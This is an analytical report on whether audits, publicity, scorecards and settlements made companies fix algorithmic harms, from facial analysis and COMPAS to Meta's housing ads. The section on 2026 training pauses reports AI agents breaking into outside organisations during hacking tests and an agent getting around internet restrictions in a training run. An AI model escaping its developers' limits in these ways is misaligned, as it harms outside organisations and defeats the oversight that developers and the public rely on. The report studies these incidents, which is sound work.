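All the more successful arrangements had outside checks, but the American reviews of the 1980s show that frequent checks are not enough. Inspectors also need a credible sanction if the company refuses to act, though they may use it rarely. The government barred only 13 contractors in fiscal years 1977 to 1980, when reviews still produced large and lasting effects. It barred four over the next five fiscal years. In a survey that Kalev and Dobbin cite, Edwards found that managers' compliance with discrimination law depended more on the severity of punishment than on the certainty of detection, which may explain why a rare but serious sanction could matter.

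Checks must continue longer for unlocked fire exits, which a manager can lock again once the inspector leaves, than for lasting repairs such as reinforced columns. Brands and unions have so far chosen to keep inspecting. They replaced the original Accord with new agreements in 2018 and 2021, and more than 175 companies joined the 2021 agreement in its first year, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. In 2023 they negotiated another binding agreement for Bangladesh. According to the International Accord, it includes inspections and a way for workers to complain. Because oversight has continued, the Accord cannot show whether factories would keep their exits unlocked without it.

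## AI companies named by researchers, journalists and scorecards

The AI companies in this section decided for themselves how to respond to findings published by researchers or journalists, or to reviews they had agreed to. Unions could take a brand to arbitration for breaking the Bangladesh Accord, and a judge can punish a company that breaks a consent decree, but nobody had comparable power over these companies. Legislators and regulators took an interest in several of the cases, but no penalty depended on whether the company repaired the fault.

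### The Gender Shades audit and its re-test

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They chose products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. Developers pay for online access to such products and build them into their own apps, so the researchers could test them as ordinary customers.

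Some standard collections of test photographs contained few people with darker skin, in one case about 5%. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Women made up 44.6% of the collection and people with darker skin 46.4%. All three products they tested made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. IBM's product misclassified 34.7% of them, compared with 0.3% of lighter-skinned men.

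The researchers borrowed their disclosure method from computer security, where people who find a flaw tell the company privately and give it time to respond before they publish. They ran the tests in May 2017 and sent the three companies an anonymised version of the paper on 19 December. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered. The table gives the share of faces that each product misclassified.

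| Company | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

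All three named companies had released new versions, which all made far fewer errors. Few AI audits have evidence of both a system change and a measured improvement on the original test. The remaining errors were still mainly on darker-skinned women, but the gap in error rates between them and the group with the fewest errors had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

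### What the re-test shows about deterrence

The figures are consistent with specific deterrence. Errors fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, and IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. But the difference in improvement between groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because the products already made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men and had little room to improve there.

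Amazon and Kairos make a poor comparison group because nobody had tested them in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% then, it would have fallen by about 19 points without anyone naming the company, as much as Microsoft's did. If it had been 31%, it would not have improved. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how quickly either company improved. They also did not choose the two at random, adding Kairos because it had publicly discussed the audit and Amazon because police forces were using its facial recognition.

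There is little sign of general deterrence. Amazon and Kairos had six months after the newspaper story to check their own products for the same fault, and both still performed badly. Kairos's founder had responded publicly to the audit, writing that the issue mattered to him personally as a minority founder, but his company's software still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Because the 2017 figures for both companies are missing, they may have improved from a worse starting point. But the contrast with US workplace safety is plausible, because an employer who read about a neighbour's fine knew that the same inspectors could visit next, while Amazon had little reason to expect another academic audit.

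IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice, compared with about 190 days for Microsoft and Megvii. IBM's release came only two weeks after the newspaper story, so the company had probably begun the work before the public knew about the finding. It therefore seems to have responded to a private finding that it knew would soon become public, whereas most of the private complaints in the Chinese factory experiment carried no threat of publicity.

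The companies may have improved their software for reasons other than being named. Facial analysis was improving quickly at the time, and large vendors may have been about to release better versions anyway. The fix also made commercial sense, because it made the products more accurate overall and seems to have consisted largely of training the software on more varied photographs. The companies gave up little or nothing by making it, so C in the deterrence formula was small and a modest threat to reputation would have been enough. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once added to the pressure, because none would want to be the only one that hadn't improved. That is reasonable, but nobody can test it with only three companies, all named together in the audit.

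The companies could also have improved on the test without improving much elsewhere. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but the paper contained enough information to rebuild the collection, and IBM had built its own version. *Saving Face*, the later audit of facial analysis, supports this possibility.

### What followed the re-test

Looking back at the case in 2023, the two researchers put more emphasis on this narrowness. They cited a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) study of 189 facial recognition algorithms, which tested whether software could tell if two photographs showed the same person. That task is closer to how police use the technology. Despite the improvements in gender classification, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

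Remediation also caused harm. To make its products work on more kinds of faces, IBM built a large facial recognition dataset from photographs on the image-sharing site Flickr. The people in the photographs had not agreed to this use. An auditor who measured only error rates would have recorded progress and missed the lack of consent.

The largest response came in June 2020, when IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to the police until Congress passed a law on it. By then, campaigners, shareholders and members of Congress had cited Gender Shades in letters, and several American cities had restricted the technology. But the companies acted more than two years after the audit and weeks after nationwide protests against racism began. The protests are the more likely immediate cause,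 although the audit had given the protesters and legislators evidence to use.

Amazon had at first disputed the finding. The executive Matt Wood called the re-test misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a post on the blog of Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. He argued that guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising a face, that the researchers had not reported how confident the software had to be before they counted its answer, and that they had tested an outdated version. Amazon had made "a significant set of improvements" in November 2018, after the re-test but before its publication. Amazon's own test of the new version on more than 12,000 photographs found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

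Some of this criticism is fair. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also complained in its *Note to Press* (2019) that headlines had confused facial analysis with facial recognition. Confidence thresholds also affect error rates. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, compared with the researchers' 17%, because it counted only answers the software gave with at least 99% confidence. But AWS recommended the 99% threshold for police trying to identify suspects, not for gender classification, and an app that requests an answer for every photograph will also receive low-confidence answers.

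If Amazon did fix the problem in November, the fix may be a case of general deterrence, since the original audit had not named Amazon. It could equally have been a routine update. Outsiders could not check either claim from the blog post, because Amazon ran the test itself and described it only briefly.

### A quick withdrawal at Twitter

Twitter gave up its image-cropping algorithm without this kind of argument. The software chose which part of a photograph to show in a user's feed. In September 2020, a researcher named Colin Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's preview showed only Madland. Other users then posted their own test images. According to *Everyday algorithm auditing*, Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but it had not anticipated how people would use it.

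Twitter's own researchers then ran a larger test. In May 2021, about eight months after the first complaints, the company reported that the algorithm favoured white people over Black people by 4 percentage points and women over men by 8. By then Twitter had begun to show whole photographs on its mobile apps.

Publicity is the most likely reason Twitter withdrew the algorithm, since the company had kept it after its own earlier checks and no regulator had threatened action. Withdrawal was easy because anyone with an account could reproduce the fault, the people affected were Twitter's own users, and the company could remove the algorithm without replacing it. The measured bias was also smaller than many of the users' examples implied, so the case does not show that companies respond in proportion to the harm.

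### COMPAS and the dispute over what counts as fair

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use to help decide matters such as bail, supervision and sentencing. Its vendor, Northpointe, used a defendant's record and questionnaire answers to estimate how likely that person was to commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years.

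Among defendants who were not charged with another crime, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

Northpointe answered within weeks. In *COMPAS Risk Scales*, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016) argued that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. By that standard, COMPAS did reasonably well. Among defendants it rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

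Both sets of figures are correct, and an invented example shows why. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, a score identifies 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it labels high risk reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk and will reoffend | 300 | 180 |
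| Labelled high risk but will not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% |

The label means the same in both groups, as Northpointe required, but a law-abiding member of group A is more than twice as likely to receive it wrongly, as ProPublica objected. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general relationship:

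false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − V) ÷ V × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, V is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders not labelled high risk. If p differs between two groups, an imperfect score cannot have the same V, m and false positive rate in both. Courts observe arrests and charges, not crimes, so heavier policing of one group would raise its measured p.

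This gave Northpointe a defensible reason not to change COMPAS, which it kept selling, later under the company name Equivant. Its customers were courts and corrections departments, not the defendants harmed by the errors, so the theory would predict little commercial pressure. The clearest early change in practice was a policy change that left the software as it was. In July 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court, ruling on a defendant's appeal, allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS scores but required the reports to carry warnings, including one about possible unfairness to minority offenders.

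ProPublica's report greatly influenced research into algorithmic fairness, but it led to much less remediation than Gender Shades, even though it was at least as well known. Microsoft and IBM could reduce errors for one group without raising them for another, and both had said they wanted to. Northpointe could have equalised the false positive rates only by giving up something else that it and some of its critics considered fair.

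### Upstart's voluntary review

Upstart is an American company whose software decides whether applicants qualify for personal loans and at what price. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, submitted loan applications that differed only in where the applicant had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Several US senators then questioned the company, and it stopped grouping colleges by their average entrance exam scores.

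In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, that the law firm Relman Colfax would independently review Upstart's models and publish reports. This gave Relman Colfax far better access than Buolamwini or ProPublica had, because it could test the models themselves and not just their outputs.

Much of the work concerned a search for less discriminatory alternatives. A company can usually build many models that predict repayment almost equally well, and some approve more Black applicants than others do. If such a model exists, US discrimination law gives a lender a reason to prefer it. The difficult question is how much accuracy, and therefore money, a lender should give up to narrow the gap in approvals.

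Relman Colfax identified a model that it considered a viable alternative, but Upstart did not agree that the loss of accuracy was acceptable. The final report, in March 2024, recorded an impasse. Under a consent decree, a judge could have heard both sides and decided, but nobody had that authority here, and the review ended without a resolution. Publicity had led Upstart to change one input to its model and undergo about four years of scrutiny, but it did not lead the company to adopt a fix that it expected to make its lending less accurate.

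Federal law already prohibited discrimination in lending, so fear of a lawsuit may be as good an explanation as publicity for the company's willingness to take part. The reports are still useful to others, such as a regulator who wants lenders to search for less discriminatory models, because they describe how one such search worked and where the parties disagreed.

### Scorecards for frontier AI developers

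A scorecard repeats the audit every year or so and names all the companies at once, which in theory should sustain pressure that fades after a single report. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as describing its training data.

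| Edition | Companies | Average score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies, in reports that the researchers then scored |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies and, for the other six, the researchers |

The rise in 2024 was partly real, because the companies' reports disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But the averages come from different groups of companies, and only those that cooperated received a score in 2024. Direct requests from researchers who would publish the answers seem to have worked with companies that were willing to reply, at least when replying took little more than staff time.

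The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and made several old ones more demanding. A company could therefore lose points without withdrawing any information. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven lost points, including Meta (down 29) and Mistral (down 37), while IBM and Writer gained. IBM's 95 was the highest score in any edition, which shows that a company could still do well under the new rules.

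Participation shows the companies' attitudes better, since it does not depend on the indicators. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. Some of that fall could be because the researchers contacted different companies. But Anthropic and Mistral both submitted reports in 2024 and did not in 2025, and none of the four companies that Stanford CRFM scored for the first time submitted one.

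Some of the best-known companies did not seem to worry about their rank. Among the six companies that all three editions covered, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place to fifth and sixth. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher than those that also sell to consumers. This fits the idea that disclosure benefits companies when customers ask for it, but four is a small sample. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, written by the index's researchers, concludes that transparency depends mostly on each company's own priorities and not on industry-wide incentives.

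The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes a broader scorecard called the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling far more capable systems. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody", according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. In that edition, Anthropic ranked highest of six companies with a C, and Meta failed.

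The top grades have barely changed since. Fortune (2025) reported in December that few companies had risen above a C and that all eight had received Ds and Fs for existential safety, meaning their preparations for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again led, with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

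Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment because it had broadened its safety tests and worked with more outside testers. Publicity may have encouraged Meta and OpenAI, but xAI was equally exposed to it and got worse. OpenAI also had its own reasons to test more as its models became better at hacking. Ranks are a poor measure of improvement, since xAI's fall would have moved Meta up a place even if Meta had changed nothing.

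Companies can also reject the standard, as Northpointe did. Mistral, which came last in its first appearance, told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit a company whose models anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. The scores mainly record policies, tests and disclosures. They do not certify how safely a model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. Even a large rise in scores would therefore not show that fewer people came to harm.

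### Voluntary commitments and Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 and 2024, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the US government. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 of them on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On the promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the company had published no evidence of keeping this promise, though it may still be protecting its weights well.

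Companies can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A version that took effect in February 2026 removed that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the safety index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated commitments to pause.

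Competition is the most likely cause, because the new condition refers directly to competitors. A pause does more commercial harm when rivals are close behind, so C had risen, and publicity did not raise R enough to match it. Anthropic may also have judged that stopping alone would not make the world safer, but outsiders cannot easily distinguish that judgement from commercial self-interest. The harm to Anthropic's reputation was evidently bearable. It came first in the next edition of the safety index, because the index compares it with companies that had made similar retreats.

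### The training pauses of 2026

Developers did pause some work later that year, after their systems broke into other organisations' computers. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that use software on their own to carry out tasks) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

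OpenAI then suspended for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release and delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

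The companies' own assessment of the risk more likely caused these pauses. The agents had escaped the limits that the developers set, which endangered the developers as well as strangers, and no law required either company to stop. Publicity probably affected the timing and the announcements, because Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI traced it. Fear of regulators is harder to rule out. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the US Federal Trade Commission had been investigating AI developers since before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

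A second pause at OpenAI suggests the August measures had not solved the problem. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

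The case for the company's own risk assessment is stronger here, at least if the chatbot incident was the trigger. OpenAI was the only party likely to notice the incident, and it stopped the run before the public heard about it. But OpenAI also decides when to resume, and nobody outside the company can overrule it. It has said it will resume once it is confident in its additional safeguards.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

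On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to accepting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

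Amodei seems to have made his pledge mainly because of how Anthropic views the risk, given the breaches it had just disclosed, though the pledge also helps a company that markets itself as careful. Publicity better explains Altman's pledge, because a rival had made a specific public promise and OpenAI would have looked reckless if it had refused to do the same so soon after the Hugging Face attack. Raji and Buolamwini thought this kind of competitive pressure had influenced the facial analysis companies. Both pledges are still only statements, and their value depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see, whether they can publish it, and what happens if a company asks them to leave.

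On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (2026).

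Political pressure is the most likely cause of the accord, since the companies signed it with the government while Congress and the Federal Trade Commission were both asking questions. The threat of strict federal rules was not strong, however, because Trump had repeatedly promised not to hold the industry back. The companies may have hoped that a voluntary accord would make binding laws seem less necessary, including the audit requirements that some US states have considered. That motive probably did not apply equally to all six, because OpenAI had publicly asked for mandatory national rules earlier the same month.

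## Housing advertisements at Meta, before and after its settlements

From 2016 onwards, journalists and researchers reported that the advertising system of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could keep people of a particular race or gender from seeing advertisements for homes and jobs. Meta settled two lawsuits over the problem, in 2019 and 2022, and the second settlement put the software that distributes its housing advertisements under a court's supervision. The publicity and the lawsuits overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate, but the case shows what Meta changed at each stage.

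### Targeting and delivery

Discrimination can occur in either of the two steps that determine who sees an advertisement on Facebook. In the first, called targeting, the advertiser chooses who may see it, such as adults who live near Chicago. In the second, called delivery, Meta's software picks which of those people will see it, since the advertiser's budget rarely covers them all.

The first press reports were about targeting. In 2016 Julia Angwin and Terry Parris of ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. Two years later, ProPublica reported that employers could use Facebook to show job advertisements only to men. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, write that reports like these led platforms to limit the targeting options for housing, employment and credit. But publicity alone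 does not explain the new limits, because the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, was also suing Facebook, and their 2019 settlement required the company to act against discrimination.

The limits did not solve the problem, because an algorithm can favour one race even when nobody selects a race. Facebook offered a tool that took an advertiser's list of people, such as a landlord's current tenants, and looked for similar users. If most of the tenants were white, the tool could find mostly white users. Facebook had a version for housing advertisements called Special Ad Audience, but Sapiezynski and colleagues audited it for a paper published in 2022 and found that the bias had persisted despite the 2019 settlement.

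Meta's delivery of advertisements was also biased. In 2019 Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues published a test for this bias that runs two advertisements at the same time, with the same audience and budget. Competition from other advertisers affects both equally, so if one reaches more women than the other, Meta's software is probably the cause. This audit and later ones found that Meta delivered housing and job advertisements unevenly by race and gender, even when the advertiser had chosen a balanced audience. The software predicts who will respond to an advertisement partly from how similar people behaved before, so it can repeat old patterns of segregation.

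Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see their advertisements, so the auditors inferred it from location. They used public voter records to build an audience of Black people from some areas and white people from others. Meta reports how often it shows an advertisement in each area, and the auditors used those figures to estimate how many of the viewers were Black.

### The 2022 lawsuit and settlement

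The US Department of Housing and Urban Development investigated Facebook and charged it with discrimination. Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, so the case passed to the Justice Department, which sued on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. A judge approved the settlement six days later.

The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* lists three allegations: that Meta let advertisers target people by characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race and religion; that its tool for finding similar users relied on those characteristics; and that its ad delivery software did too.

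Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing and not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options related to protected characteristics. It also had until December 2022 to build a system that would reduce the racial and gender disparities in ad delivery. If the Justice Department found the system inadequate, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would go ahead.

Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed. That is trivial for a company of its size. By comparison, Meta is expected to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years under a child-safety decree approved in August 2026, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026). Under the deterrence formula, such a small penalty could not have justified rebuilding the delivery software, even if Meta had been certain to pay it. Meta more likely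 wanted to avoid a long trial and a judgment with possibly harsher terms.

The two sides agreed on numerical targets for the new system in January 2023. That agreement extended the settlement and the court's oversight to 27 June 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023).

### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta's solution, the Variance Reduction System, compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the people who could have seen it, then changes Meta's bids to make the two groups more alike. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's steps, using documents from Meta, the Justice Department and the independent reviewer.

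Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to adults in one city. The system first calculates the eligible ratio, which is each group's share of the advertising impressions that the landlord's chosen audience has recently received. Each time Meta shows somebody an advertisement counts as one impression. If that audience received 10 million impressions from all advertisers in the past 30 days, and 5 million went to men, the eligible ratio is 50% men and 50% women.

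Once the landlord's advertisement is running, the system calculates the delivery ratio, which is each group's share of that advertisement's impressions. If Meta has shown it 400 times to men and 600 times to women, the delivery ratio is 40% men and 60% women.

The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

A variance of 0.1, or 10%, means that 100 of the 1,000 impressions would have to move from women to men for the ratios to match. Halving the sum avoids counting each of those impressions twice, once as a loss for women and once as a gain for men.

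The system calculates variance by race in the same way, with four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Users tell Meta their gender, but Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It also adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy.

To reduce the variance, the system intervenes in the auction that Meta holds whenever it has space to show a user an advertisement. The advertisement with the highest total value wins:

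total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Meta usually sets the bid itself, within the advertiser's budget. Suppose it bids $5 for the landlord, the chance of a click is 2%, and the quality score is worth $0.02. The total value is $5 × 2% + $0.02 = $0.12, so the landlord's advertisement loses to a shoe advertisement with a total value of $0.13. If the system multiplies the landlord's bid by 1.2, the total rises to $0.14 and the landlord's advertisement wins.

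The system uses a numerical summary of the person in each auction, together with the latest variance, to predict whether a higher or lower bid would bring the ratios closer. It does not receive that person's race or gender. It measures the variance again and repeats the process while the advertisement runs. The landlord does not see the adjustments or their cost.

### Targets and reported results

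The settlement sets coverage targets, which specify the share of housing advertisements whose variance must stay within 10% or 5%. The table shows the first and final targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, and the results from a later review.

| Variance | Target by April 2023 | Target by December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
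| Gender, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The results come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consultancy that served as independent reviewer under the settlement. Meta also met slightly lower targets for a larger group, all housing advertisements with at least 300 impressions. The share of that group with a racial variance of at most 10% rose from 75.6% in Guidehouse's first report to 83.8% by the summer of 2024.

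Both parties to the settlement described it as a success. The U.S. Department of Justice concluded in a January 2023 press release, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, that the system would "substantially reduce" the disparities, and said that it would operate on all housing advertisements. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) says that the system makes the audience that sees an advertisement more closely reflect the audience eligible to see it, and that Meta will extend the system to advertisements for jobs and credit.

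It is hard to tell from the targets how much Meta had to improve. Meta had already built the system when the two sides agreed on the targets, so it probably knew which figures it could reach. The results tables compare Meta with its targets, not with its record before the system existed. Coverage rose between the first report and 2024, which suggests progress, but the system was running during the period the first report covered.

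### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, though the Justice Department had to consent. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a file listing each housing advertisement with at least 300 impressions, the impressions by group, and Meta's calculation of the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage from these figures, and its results matched Meta's exactly.

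The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the impression counts were right, because Guidehouse took them from Meta. As Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse ran no test advertisements of its own and received no information about costs. It could not have noticed if the system had made housing advertisements more expensive.

Guidehouse repeated Meta's calculations and also tested its method on artificial data. It found that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold, a probability of 50%, because it was standard practice. It also found that Meta had left some impressions out of the calculation, for instance when it did not know a user's gender. Guidehouse calculated that these omissions and some undersized samples were too minor to change whether Meta had met the targets.

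The settlement required Meta to give the reviewer, Guidehouse, any information it needed to verify compliance, and the court could settle disputes about what that included. The review was therefore narrow partly because Guidehouse had to establish only whether Meta had met the agreed targets, not whether fewer people were missing out on housing. By contrast, the law firm that reviewed Upstart's lending could examine the models closely, but nobody could order the company to act on its advice.

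### An independent test

Imana and colleagues did what Guidehouse had not. They bought advertisements and compared what happened with and without the system.

The researchers could not run a housing advertisement without the system, because Meta may reject unlabelled housing advertisements. Instead, they used advertisements for other things, including a hair product, golf, two universities and financial services. They ran each one twice, once with the "housing" label, which activates the system, and once without it. Each version ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The researchers drew balanced audiences of Black and white men and women from North Carolina's voter records, and gave the two versions separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure variance by race and half by gender.

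The system reduced racial variance from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all of them, and to below 5% in 15. Gender variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the other 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

This result is somewhat circular. The researchers did not know the eligible ratio that Meta used, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the advertisements that ran with the system on. Those advertisements were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But the researchers also checked how many people on their lists Meta had matched to real accounts. Of those matches, 43% were Black and 57% white, almost the same as the estimate of 42% and 58%, so the result is probably sound.

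The system also reduced the number of people the advertisements reached by 9.8% on average, and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. Meta would still receive a landlord's full budget, so the landlord and the people who no longer saw the advertisement would lose out. Similarly, factory owners in Bangladesh paid for much of the safety work that the foreign brands had agreed to.

These were small, short campaigns, and the average for larger ones could differ. The two versions also had different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have affected them differently, though the researchers repeated each test with three sets of people. If the housing label changes delivery in some other way, the measured effect of the system would include that change.

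The extra cost seems avoidable. In another 36 comparisons, the researchers divided the $20 equally between separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Ordinary advertisers could not easily do this, because they rarely know the race of their audience, but Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes.

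### How Meta could meet the targets without helping anyone

Compliance with the settlement was measured by the share of advertisements with a low variance. Imana and colleagues identify three ways Meta could satisfy this measure without fixing the harm, which was that people did not learn about homes they might have rented or bought.

The first problem is that the measure counts impressions instead of people. If Meta shows an advertisement once each to 100 men, and 100 times to one woman, both genders receive 100 impressions. With an eligible ratio of 50/50, the variance is zero, although only one woman has learned about the flat. Counting the people reached in each group would prevent this.

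Meta could also equalise the groups by showing the advertisement to fewer people in the better-served group, which researchers call levelling down. Suppose a flat's advertisement would have reached 600 women and 400 men, once each. If the system cuts the number of women to 400, the variance disappears, but no more men see the advertisement. Something similar happened in four of the six test pairs that used the hair product advertisement, where both groups being compared saw less of it when the system was on.

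The third gap is that every advertisement counts equally towards coverage, whether it has 2,000 impressions or 2 million. Meta is allowed to let 19% of advertisements in the larger category exceed the 10% limit on racial variance, and it could choose the largest ones. The researchers gauged the possible effect using nearly 33,000 American political advertisements, because Meta publishes data on their size. The largest 19% accounted for about 79% of all impressions. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target even if most impressions came from advertisements that exceeded the limit.

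Nobody has shown that Meta neglected large campaigns. The Justice Department said the system would operate on every housing advertisement, and Guidehouse reported slightly higher coverage among advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions than among all those with at least 300. That difference is only weak evidence against neglect, because the first group mixes moderately sized campaigns with enormous ones. Guidehouse could have checked by reporting coverage separately for campaigns of different sizes, as the researchers recommend.

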